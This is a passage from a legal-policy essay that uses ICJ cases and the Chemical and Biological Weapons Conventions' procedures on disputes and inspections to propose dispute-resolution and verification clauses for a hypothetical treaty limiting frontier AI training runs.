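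A court would find this harder than the whaling case because researchers have no accepted formula for the size of model a safety study needs. B might also give a plausible reason for almost any size. The treaty could help by requiring B to submit, before training, a plan that states the research question, the reasons for the chosen size, the smaller alternatives B rejected and an end date.

The drafters should also limit what B can do with the model once the research ends, for example by requiring B to delete it or keep it under supervision. A run that was reasonable for safety research could still leave B with a model of great commercial or military value, and the whaling test would not stop B from using it.

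Judges may not read an exemption narrowly. Australia and New Zealand, the latter as an intervener, asked the ICJ to read Article VIII narrowly. The court refused because the Convention aims both to conserve whales and to allow sustainable whaling. An AI treaty would probably have a similar pair of aims, limiting dangerous models while encouraging useful ones.

An exemption for national security would depend even more on its wording. Japan stressed the words "thinks fit" in Article VIII, but the judges held that these gave it discretion over whether to grant a permit and on what conditions, not over whether the whaling was for research, which could not "depend simply on that State's perception". The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade goes further and lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. In Nicaragua's case against the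 United States in 1986, the Court contrasted that phrase with the single word "necessary" in another treaty, and decided for itself whether the American measures were necessary under that treaty.

If an AI treaty exempted any training run that a party "considers necessary" for its security, a court could probably do little more than check whether that party acted in good faith. Military powers will want that wording. If the other parties have to accept it, they could still set a higher limit that applies even to security projects and require notice of each run's size.

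In the whaling case, the judges could test Japan's reasoning because its plan was public and nobody disputed how many whales it had killed. A government claiming a security exemption would probably keep the size and purpose of its training run secret, so a court would have very little evidence for testing its reasoning.

### How Japan left

The Court ordered Japan to revoke its JARPA II permits and issue no more under that programme. It declined to order Japan to refrain from any special-permit whaling that was not for research, because the Convention already prohibited such whaling for every party. It said it expected Japan to consider the judgment when deciding whether to grant future permits.

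Japan obeyed the order and killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. It then designed a new programme, NEWREP-A, which set a target of 333 minke whales a year for twelve years and excluded fin whales and humpbacks. An expert panel convened by the Commission found in 2015 that the proposal had not shown a need to kill whales. Japan went ahead that December and killed 333 in each of the next four seasons. A post on Völkerrechtsblog (2015) called the renewed push for whaling unsurprising and suggested that Owada's dissent explained why the judgment might not have convinced the Japanese authorities.

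The new target was well below the old one, and NEWREP-A might have passed the Court's test. Australia could not sue again on the same basis to find out, because on 6 October 2015 Japan had replaced its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction with one that excluded disputes about research on, or the conservation, management or exploitation of, the living resources of the sea.

In September 2018, the Commission voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal to resume some commercial whaling. Japan announced in December that it would leave the Convention, and its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day and ended its Antarctic hunt. The vote was a more immediate cause of the withdrawal than the judgment, which was nearly five years old, but the judgment had made the research exemption harder to use as an alternative to commercial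 whaling.

Australia therefore got an end to Japanese whaling in the Antarctic, even though Japan was no longer bound by the moratorium. State A could not expect a similar consolation if B left an AI treaty and trained large models only on its own territory, because B would then be doing what A had sued to prevent.

If the AI treaty had a compromissory clause, B could not narrow its consent on its own, as Japan did, while remaining a party, unless the treaty allowed it. A should also ask for an order that covers successor projects. Australia's original application sought guarantees about JARPA II "or any similar program", but its final requests dropped that phrase. The treaty could also require a party that had misused an exemption to get the agency's approval before its next exempt run.

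No clause can keep a determined government in a treaty, and making withdrawal too difficult would discourage governments from joining. The drafters can still make withdrawal slower and less rewarding. Japan left about six months after announcing its withdrawal, which would be too little warning if B already had a data centre ready for a forbidden training run. A longer notice period would give the other parties time to negotiate or prepare. The treaty could also preserve the court's jurisdiction over breaches committed before the withdrawal, and keep restrictions in force on any model B had trained under an exemption.

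## Cases stopped before the merits: the respondent's consent

In 2015 Japan changed its declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which ruled out a second whaling case before Australia could bring one. Other governments have stopped even the first case against them. A court cannot hear a case without the respondent's consent, even if the respondent owes the duty to every party or the claimant has an obvious injury.

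### Sudan v United Arab Emirates

Civil war broke out in Sudan in April 2023 between the army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces. On 5 March 2025 Sudan sued the United Arab Emirates (UAE) under the Genocide Convention, accusing it of supporting the group. Sudan alleged that the group's fighters had murdered, raped and driven out the Masalit, a people who live mainly in West Darfur. Sudan did not need to rely on *Belgium v Senegal*, because the alleged victims lived on its territory and it could present itself as an injured state.

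The UAE joined the Convention in 2005 with a reservation to Article IX, the clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice. No state, including Sudan, objected to the reservation. In *Sudan v. United Arab Emirates* (2025), the Court recorded that Sudan tried to avoid the reservation in two ways.

Sudan's lawyers called the reservation vague because it mentioned disputes about the "interpretation, application or fulfilment" of the Convention but omitted Article IX's next words, on a state's responsibility for genocide. The judges replied that Article IX introduces those words with "including", so the general phrase already covers them. Sudan also argued that the reservation was invalid because it defeated the Convention's object and purpose, the test from the 1951 advisory opinion. The judges disagreed because the reservation excluded one method of settling disputes without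 affecting the ban on genocide, and because the Court had given effect to similar reservations before, including one by the United States in 1999.

In *Sudan v UAE*, the Court refused to order provisional measures by fourteen votes to two. It also struck the case from its list by nine votes to seven, two months after Sudan had filed it. Shrivastava (2025), in *Removing Sudan v UAE from the ICJ's General List*, notes that observers widely considered the refusal predictable, and he concentrates on the closer vote. Five of the seven judges who opposed removing the case had agreed that the Court could not order provisional measures. Had the seven prevailed, Sudan could have challenged the validity of the UAE's reservation at a full hearing, although it would probably have lost.

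The order ends with a reminder that the UAE must still comply with the Convention and remains responsible for any breach, whether or not a court can hear the case. If State B opted out of an AI treaty's disputes clause, State A would likewise keep its right but could not obtain an interim order, the ruling most likely to come before a training run ends.

### Whether the respondent knew of the claim

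The United States repeatedly tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, while it administered the islands for the UN. On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands, by then independent, filed applications against all nine states it said possessed such weapons. It accused them of breaching a duty to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes that duty on its parties, and the Marshall Islands argued that customary law imposes it on all other states.

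Only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands invited the other six, including the United States and China, to consent to this one case, and none did. States occasionally accept such invitations, as France did in 2006 when it agreed to let Djibouti sue it, but a government accused of secretly training a forbidden model would have little reason to accept.

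The three remaining cases failed because the judges found no dispute. The International Court of Justice explained in *Marshall Islands v. United Kingdom* (2016) that a dispute exists only if, before the claimant sued, the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the claimant positively opposed its views. Otherwise, the judges said, the respondent would have no chance to react to the complaint before the case began.

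The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two speeches. In September 2013 its foreign minister urged all nuclear-weapon states at the UN to "intensify efforts" towards disarmament, which the judges read as an appeal rather than an accusation. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, its delegation accused states with nuclear arsenals of "failing to fulfil their legal obligations", but the United Kingdom was not there, and the speech neither named it nor described anything it had done. The two states had also voted on opposite sides of a UN disarmament resolution. The judges gave this little weight because such resolutions contain many propositions, and a government's view of each cannot be inferred from one vote. The Marshall Islands accepted that nobody had raised the matter with senior British officials who visited the islands before the lawsuit.

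The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and President Ronny Abraham used his casting vote to uphold the objection. They then held by nine votes to seven that the case could not proceed. The votes in the Indian and Pakistani cases were nine to seven, according to Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*.

Judge James Crawford, the former special rapporteur on state responsibility, wrote in dissent that the International Court of Justice had never before rejected a case outright because no dispute existed when the claimant sued, and he called awareness a new requirement. Yusuf, in *Dissenting opinion of Vice-President Yusuf*, called it a clear departure from earlier decisions. The majority had a fair point about giving the respondent a chance to answer. But it dismissed a case that one letter would probably have saved, even though it also said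 that a claimant need not send a formal protest or notice.

The Marshall Islands could not simply write that letter and sue the United Kingdom again. In February 2017 that country amended its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude claims about nuclear disarmament, unless the other four nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consented and took part.

State A could pass the awareness test easily, as The Gambia did with public speeches and one diplomatic note. But A's letter has to describe the suspected conduct. Once A names a data centre, State B knows where A is looking and can erase the logs before a court orders it to keep them. A does not have to reveal how it learned of the conduct, but B's engineers may be able to guess.

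### When the state responsible is absent

B's consent may not be enough if the case depends on the conduct of another state that has not consented. This rule comes from a dispute over the National Bank of Albania's gold, which German forces took from Rome in 1943. After the war, France, Britain and the United States had to decide who should receive it. Britain claimed it because Albania had not paid the damages the Court had awarded Britain after mines struck its warships. Italy claimed it as compensation because Albania had confiscated the bank's assets and Italy held most of the bank's shares.

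In *Monetary Gold* (1954), Italy sued France, the United Kingdom and the United States, all of which had consented to the case. The Court declined to decide Italy's claim because it would first have had to rule on whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not consented. The Court said Albania's legal interests would have formed "the very subject-matter of the decision".

Portugal met the same obstacle when it sued Australia over East Timor, a former Portuguese colony that Indonesia had invaded in 1975. In 1989 Australia had made a treaty with Indonesia on exploiting the oil and gas under the sea between Australia and East Timor. In 1995 the Court refused, by fourteen votes to two, to rule on Australia's conduct, because it would have had to decide whether Indonesia had any right to make the treaty, and Indonesia had not accepted its jurisdiction. Portugal had argued that the duty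 to respect the East Timorese people's right to self-determination was owed to all states. The judges agreed, but held that the character of a duty and the rule of consent were "two different things".

In 1992 the Court held that the rule did not stop Nauru from suing Australia alone over phosphate mining, although Australia had administered the island jointly with New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A ruling against Australia might have embarrassed the other two, but the judges could decide the case without first finding them responsible.

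This problem is unusually likely to arise with frontier AI because several countries may contribute to one model. Suppose a company based in State C rents a data centre in State B, fills it with chips exported by State D, and trains a model above the treaty's limit. Only some of these states accept the court's jurisdiction. Whether State A, another party to the treaty, can sue one of them alone depends largely on how the treaty words that state's duty.

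| State A sues | Wording of the duty | Must the court first judge an absent state? |
|---|---|---|
| B, where the data centre is | Prevent any training run above the limit on its territory | No |
| B | Do not assist another party's breach | Yes, C |
| C, where the company is based | Stop its companies from exceeding the limit anywhere | No |
| D, which exported the chips | Do not supply a party that is in breach | Yes, B |
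| D | Export large orders only to registered data centres | No |

In the rows marked "No", the court might have to find that the training run took place, but it would not have to decide whether any absent state had broken the law. It would have to decide that if drafters copied the general rule on complicity in Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, because under that rule a state is responsible for assisting another only if the other's act is itself wrongful.

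The United Kingdom had also objected in 2016 that the other nuclear powers were absent from the case, but the Court did not decide that objection. Judge Crawford thought it belonged to the merits, while *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari* argues that the Court should have ruled on the remaining objections at once. Judge Peter Tomka accepted that a dispute existed but voted to stop the case because he did not think the Court could assess British conduct without the other nuclear states. His reasoning suits a duty to negotiate, which no government can fulfil alone, but would be much weaker against a training limit, which a state can obey whatever others do.

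### What the United States and China have accepted

The United Nations' official record of the parties to the *Convention against Torture* lists any reservation a state has made to Article 30(1), the clause Belgium used against Senegal. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the prevention and punishment of the crime of genocide* lists reservations to Article IX of the Genocide Convention. The third route to the Court is a declaration accepting its jurisdiction in general, as Australia and Japan had both done before the whaling case.

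| Route to the Court | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Article 30(1), Convention against Torture | Not bound, but may agree in a particular case | Not bound |
| Article IX, Genocide Convention | Only with its specific consent in each case | Not bound |
| General jurisdiction | Acceptance ended in April 1986 | No acceptance in force |

Several governments objected to the American reservation to Article IX. Mexico considered it invalid, and the Netherlands declared that it did not regard the United States as a party to the Convention. These objections did not give anyone access to the Court. Under Article 21 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if a state objects to a reservation but keeps the treaty in force with the state that made it, the excluded provision still does not apply between them. Reservations are also reciprocal, so the United States and China cannot sue anyone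 under the clauses they excluded.

The Court's general jurisdiction would not supply the missing consent. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists 74 states that accept it. The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. Many acceptances also have conditions that would slow a complaint about a training run. Canada requires six months' written notice of a claim and of the intention to sue. Australia excludes cases brought by a state that accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than twelve months earlier.

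If an AI treaty copied Article 30, including its opt-out, the United States and China would very probably opt out again. The court could then hear cases against smaller parties but not against the two countries with most of the leading developers. Smaller governments would have good reason to resent this, and either power could exceed the training limit without having to defend itself in court.

### Nicaragua's unpaid judgment

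Nicaragua's case against the United States shows that a claimant may gain little even when the Court has jurisdiction. Nicaragua sued the United States on 9 April 1984 for arming the contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. The United States had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction in 1946, on terms that required six months' notice to end it. Three days before Nicaragua sued, Secretary of State George Shultz had written to the UN that this acceptance would immediately cease to cover disputes with Central American states. The International Court of Justice (1984) held the United States to the notice period and accepted the case.

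The United States then stopped taking part. In October 1985 it gave notice that it was ending its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, although the State Department said it would still litigate under clauses in particular treaties, according to *The United States Should Accept, by a New Declaration, the General Compulsory Jurisdiction of the World Court*. A state cannot end a pending case by withdrawing its consent, so the judges continued without the United States. On 27 June 1986 they held, by twelve votes to three on the main points, that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua, and that it owed reparation.

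Article 94 of the UN Charter obliges every member to comply with the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party. If the losing state does not comply, the winner may turn to the Security Council, which may recommend or order measures but has no duty to act. Nicaragua did so, and on 28 October 1986 eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling for full and immediate compliance. Three abstained, and the United States vetoed the resolution. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but that rule does not mention Article 94. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, after a change of government, without having received reparation.

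Either the United States or China could also use its veto to protect an ally that had lost a case. Enforcement of provisional measures is even less certain, because the paragraph of Article 94 on the Security Council refers only to "a judgment". Lawyers disagree about whether the Council could use it to enforce such measures.

### The clauses, and whether the leading AI states would sign them

| Obstacle | Possible clause |
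|---|---|
| A party opts out of the court | "No Party may make a reservation to this Article." |
| A party has not accepted general jurisdiction | "Any Party may refer any dispute under this Treaty to the Court." |
| The respondent denies knowing of the claim | "A dispute exists fourteen days after one Party notifies another in writing of the obligation and conduct concerned, unless they have settled the matter." |
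| The case depends on an absent state | "Each Party must perform its obligations whether or not another Party has breached this Treaty." |
| The losing state ignores the judgment | "A Party that does not comply loses its vote in the Agency and its access to licensed chips until it complies." |

The ban on reservations has a precedent in the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, which lets international experts visit places of detention. A survey by the United Nations (2005) lists the protocol among the treaties that prohibit reservations entirely. The disputes article should be in the AI treaty itself, because a government can easily leave a separate protocol while staying in the main treaty. The United States left the protocol on disputes about consular relations in 2005, a year after Mexico won a case under it, but stayed in the main consular treaty.

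A standing duty to keep records of large training runs would reduce the risk that A's letter prompts B to destroy evidence. The clause on absent states helps only if the treaty also gives each state a duty of its own, as in the chip example. The drafters could add a promise by permanent members of the Security Council not to veto enforcement. A veto that broke this promise would still be valid, so penalties that the parties can apply without the Council are more dependable. If the parties agreed on those penalties in advance, a non-injured state would also not have to rely on countermeasures.

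All this may be more than the leading AI states would accept. The United States signed the Genocide Convention in 1948 but did not ratify it until 1988. According to the Congressional Research Service (1985), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted by only nine to eight to add conditions, including American consent to each case under Article IX. The ratification kept that condition. If a committee majority wanted such conditions on a ban on genocide, senators would probably be more reluctant to accept a court that could order an American company to delete its best model. Neither the United States nor China has joined the optional protocol on detention visits.

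The United States and China have a more encouraging record on trade. Both belong to the World Trade Organization, whose members cannot opt out of its system for settling disputes, and both have brought and lost cases there. They accepted this system because membership gave them access to other countries' markets. An AI treaty could offer something comparable, such as access to chips or the right to inspect rivals' data centres. But both governments have also resisted compulsory procedures after accepting them. The United States blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body, leaving it with too few members to hear new appeals after December 2019. China joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has compulsory procedures, but refused to take part when the Philippines brought an arbitration over the South China Sea, and rejected the award in 2016.

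A state can later withdraw its reservation, as Poland did in December 2025 with its reservation to Article 30(1) of the Convention against Torture, 36 years after ratifying the treaty. A frontier AI treaty could let a party exclude the court's jurisdiction for a fixed period, after which the exclusion would lapse unless the party publicly renewed it.

If the United States and China refuse to join a treaty with a compulsory court, the other parties should let states opt out of the court's jurisdiction rather than go ahead without the two countries. A training limit that binds both powers would do more good than a court with jurisdiction over everyone else. In return, the drafters could require any state that opts out to accept inspections at another party's request, so that inspectors could still find out whether it had broken the limit.

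## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a right to demand facts

The United States and China do not let other parties sue them under the conventions on torture and genocide, but both have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any party can demand an inspection on their territory. The convention took effect in April 1997 and has 193 parties. It bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and it allows no reservations to its articles. A party that suspects another of cheating can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both agree, but it can demand facts without the other's consent.

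The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs the system. All the parties meet in its Conference, and 41 of them sit on its Executive Council. A Director-General leads its staff, the Technical Secretariat, which includes the inspectors.

### Declarations, routine inspections and questions

Within 30 days of joining, each party must declare any chemical weapons it has and the plants that made them. It must also report every year on civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set quantities. Inspectors check these declarations. They visit weapons sites until the party has destroyed everything there, and they also visit civilian plants, many of them chosen partly at random.

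The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, and describes these routine visits as cooperative events. The visits are good at catching errors in a declaration but much less useful against a government that leaves a secret plant out of its declaration, because inspectors have no routine reason to go there.

A party with such a suspicion can use *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention to question the other government directly. That government must reply within 10 days with enough information to settle the doubt, and must explain how the information settles it. The party can instead ask the Executive Council to obtain the answer. The Council forwards the question within 24 hours, and the same 10-day limit applies. If the answer is inadequate, the party can ask for more, and the Council may have the Director-General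 set up a group of experts to examine the available information. After 60 days without a solution, or sooner in an urgent case, the party can request a special session of the Conference.

These steps are optional. Article IX says parties should try to clear up doubts among themselves "whenever possible", but a government may demand an inspection at once. Belgium, by contrast, could not skip the steps required before suing Senegal.

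### How a challenge inspection works

Article IX gives "each State Party" the right to request a challenge inspection of any place under another party's jurisdiction or control. The requesting state need not show an injury or any link to the suspected breach. The drafters made explicit the kind of entitlement that the judges in *Belgium v Senegal* had to infer. If State A suspected State B of making nerve agent at a pesticide factory, it could request an inspection under the time limits in Article IX and the Convention's annex on verification.

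| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The Executive Council may vote to stop the inspection | Within 12 hours of receiving A's request |
| The Director-General passes the request to B | At least 12 hours before the inspectors reach B's point of entry |
| B starts recording all vehicles that leave the site | Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in B |
| B brings the inspectors to the edge of the site | Within 36 hours of their arrival |
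| B gives them access inside | Within 108 hours of their arrival |
| The inspectors finish their work | Within 84 hours, unless B agrees to more |

The voting rule favours A. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all the Executive Council's members, which means at least 31 of the 41, vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention, and neither A nor B may take part in the decision. Because the threshold is a share of all members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote for the inspection.

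B can keep the inspectors out of the buildings for up to 108 hours after they arrive, so even with the minimum 12 hours' notice it can have five days to prepare. B would struggle to remove every trace of a nerve agent from a factory in that time, but it could easily delete a computer log, so an AI treaty would need a shorter limit.

The Director-General chooses the team that searches the site, and the requesting state's officials do not take part in the search. The requesting state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees. If the inspected state refuses the observer, the final report must record the refusal.

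### Managed access

B's factory may contain commercial or military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The verification annex therefore lets B negotiate with the inspectors over what they see, an arrangement known as managed access. B may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the Convention's lists or their breakdown products. It may also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to a particular area.

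In return, B must allow the greatest degree of access it can, subject to any constitutional rules on searches and property. If it closes off part of the site, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in some other way, and it may not use its right to protect secrets to hide a breach. The inspectors must report what they found and assess how much access and cooperation B gave.

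Governments with large chemical industries and secret military sites probably accepted inspections anywhere only because the treaty allowed managed access. Governments with AI laboratories would want something similar. The chemical rules would have to change, though, because they allow computers to be logged off, which in a data centre could hide the evidence the inspectors came for.

Even with this protection, the law that Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Convention allows the President to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The Convention contains no such exception, so a refusal would put the United States in breach. Parliaments might likewise write their own exceptions into domestic law after ratification of an AI treaty. The drafters could provide that the treaty does not bind the other parties towards a state until that state shows that its law lets inspectors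 in.

The final report of a challenge inspection goes to every party. The Executive Council then considers whether B broke the Convention and whether A abused its right to request the inspection. If A did, it may have to pay some of the costs. NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* notes that the Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. So although a minority can keep an inspection from being stopped, A needs broad support for any action on the results.

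### Why nobody has used it

*Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, an overview from the Indian defence institute IDSA, calls challenge inspection the Convention's most significant aspect. Yet no party is known to have requested one in nearly 30 years. A request could hardly have stayed secret, because it goes to the 41 governments on the Executive Council and the inspection report goes to all the parties.

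Parties have not requested inspections even when they suspected violations. In the Convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. Arms control specialists have offered several explanations for this restraint.

A request is a public accusation, and it may damage relations with the accused state and its friends for years. It also invites retaliation, because B has the same right and can send inspectors to one of A's sensitive sites. A may have to reveal intelligence, since its request must include all appropriate information behind the suspicion. If the inspectors find nothing, because A was wrong or because B cleaned up in time, B can present their report as proof of innocence.

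Governments also have milder options. After a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, the United Kingdom asked the OPCW for technical help on British territory and did not request an inspection in Russia. The procedure's disuse has probably also discouraged governments from using it. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described a possible request as "uncharted territory". The first government to make one would face the political consequences without knowing how well the procedure works.

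The right may deter cheating without anyone using it. This is hard to test, because no one can observe the violations it prevents. It did not deter Syria, which kept undeclared weapons for years after joining. But Syria is an imperfect test of the procedure, since special decisions in 2013 had already given inspectors wide access there and let other parties point them to suspicious sites.

### The questions to Russia about Navalny

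In August 2020 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Tomsk, in Siberia. Doctors later treated him in Berlin, and Germany concluded that someone had poisoned him with a nerve agent of the Novichok group, which the Soviet Union had developed. The OPCW confirmed this in October 2020, according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021). Russia denied involvement and declined to open an investigation.

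On 5 October 2021, the United Kingdom asked Russia four questions on behalf of 45 states, using the 10-day procedure in Article IX. The states wanted to know what Russia had done about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny (Quinn 2021, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*). None of the 45 had to show that the attack had harmed it or its citizens.

Two days later, Russia sent its own questions under the same paragraph to France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom. All four replied on 18 October, within the deadline. Sweden referred the questions about the chemical's formula to Germany, and France answered that Russia was responsible for investigating a crime on its own territory. The Russian Federation (2021) called the replies "bereft of substance". The United Kingdom (2021) told the annual Conference that Russia's response had not attempted to answer the four questions.

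Both sides could therefore say that they had replied and that the other had not. Article IX requires an answer "sufficient" to settle the doubt, but in direct exchanges it appoints no one to decide whether an answer is sufficient. An AI treaty could close this gap by having its agency decide within a few days and by making an inspection automatic if the answer is inadequate.

The episode is also good evidence that governments are right to expect retaliation. Four questions drew counter-questions within two days, so an inspection of a Russian laboratory would very likely have drawn a demand to inspect a Western one. Meier and Kelle (2021) wrote that Russia had closed off the least confrontational way of settling the matter, and that other governments would have to weigh the need for clarity against the risk of alienating Russia and its allies from the Convention.

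None of the 45 states went on to request a challenge inspection. Political caution may not be the only reason. Inspectors need a place to inspect, and more than a year after the attack there was no obvious site where they could have expected to find proof of who had ordered it. Russia had earlier invited OPCW experts, but the organisation's head, Fernando Arias, said conditions set by the Russian authorities had prevented the visit, according to Daily Times' *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia over chemical weapons*.

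### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. Other countries destroyed the chemicals it handed over in 2014, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it had declared, so Syria appeared to have disarmed.

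The inspectors soon doubted that the declaration was complete. A special team began questioning Syria about it in 2014 and eventually listed 26 unresolved issues, only seven of which Syria had settled by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The others involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

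Meanwhile, chemical attacks continued. The OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A joint body with the UN could name those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the parties voted to give the OPCW itself that task, and it set up the Investigation and Identification Team. In 2020 the team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* pointed out that this was the first time the Secretariat had formally accused a party of using chemical weapons.

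An AI treaty should give its agency, from the start, the power to name the responsible party. The OPCW gained this power for Syria only after nearly five years of disputes, and governments were still debating its role in identifying perpetrators at their 2025 Conference, judging by the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025).

In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, declare the facilities behind the 2017 attacks and resolve the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of these. On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights and some other privileges, SpaceWar reported. Russia, China and Iran voted against. No member had received this penalty before, according to Newsday (2026).

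The parties could act without knowing where the missing weapons were, because an investigation had tied Syria to the attacks and the Syrian government had failed to explain the gaps in its declaration. An AI treaty could likewise penalise unexplained gaps in a party's register of data centres, so that the other parties would not have to locate a secret site first. But the penalty must be severe enough to change a government's behaviour. Losing its vote in The Hague evidently mattered little to Assad's government, which met none of the three demands before it fell.

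### What inspectors found after December 2024

Syria's new authorities let the inspectors return in March 2025. The OPCW had information that more than 100 locations beyond the declared 26 might have been involved in the weapons programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited over 20 sites, interviewed former weapons experts and received boxes of documents. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. At several undeclared sites, the inspectors found dozens of bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta. Syria's UN ambassador gave totals of 32 visits and more than 60,000 pages, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Russia's delegate said that others must check the findings carefully before assigning blame.

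In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that in August inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

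The original decision would have suspended Syria's rights until it completed all three measures demanded in 2020. In November 2025 the Conference relaxed this condition by letting the Executive Council take account of "any progress made", and added in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) that the decision set no precedent. The drafters of an AI treaty could provide in advance for progress to be taken into account. A new government that opens its predecessor's sites should not have to wait for a perfect declaration to regain its rights, since such a declaration may be impossible. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, did not expect a fully accurate declaration. Israeli airstrikes had complicated the search, and 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from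 a site near Aleppo.

Syria shows how much inspectors depend on the host government, since a right to go anywhere is worth much less when nobody outside the government knows where to look. For more than ten years inspectors could say that Syria's declaration was unreliable, but they found the hidden bombs only after a new government helped them search. War and poor security explain some of the delay, as does the old government's obstruction, which included refusing one inspector a visa.

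### The Biological Weapons Convention

Inspectors who can't find everything are still better than none. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, 22 years before the chemical treaty, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or, under Article VI, complain to the UN Security Council. Parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but a permanent member can veto it.

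The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a vast secret weapons programme in violation of it. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments had no right to send inspectors, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. The parties later spent years negotiating a protocol on inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

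Russia became the first state to use Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention in October 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories. Both denied the accusation. Russia asked the Security Council to set up a commission to investigate, but only China voted with it. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

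Most governments found the accusation unconvincing, but the treaty had no neutral inspectors who could have visited the laboratories and reported on them. Under an AI treaty without an inspectorate, an honest State B would likewise struggle to disprove a false charge without opening its data centres to a rival.

### Inspections that need no accusation

The OPCW's inspectors have made thousands of routine visits and no challenge inspections. The Convention authorises both, so legal rights don't easily explain the difference. A routine visit happens because a plant is on a list, so nobody has to accuse its government. If an AI treaty allowed inspections only when a party demanded them, a party that suspected another might well decide that its trade with that state, or the secrecy of its own laboratories, mattered more than its suspicion. The optional complaints procedure in Article 21 of the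 Convention against Torture also depends on one government accusing another.

An AI treaty could therefore make most inspections automatic. The agency could inspect every declared site above a certain size at regular intervals and choose smaller ones at random. The treaty could also require it to inspect after certain events, such as an inadequate answer to a question or a large discrepancy between the chips a party has imported and those it has declared. The drafters should define these events narrowly enough that the agency has little discretion, because its director would otherwise face much of the pressure that now deters governments.

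A demand based on suspicion can provoke a crisis even when it comes from an international agency rather than a rival. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

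A treaty can also let governments choose the site without making an accusation. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty that expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's declared bases without alleging a breach. They carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic halted them in 2020. An AI treaty might let each party request two inspections a year without giving reasons. The host could still resent a visit, but the requests would be routine if a government used its quota every year.

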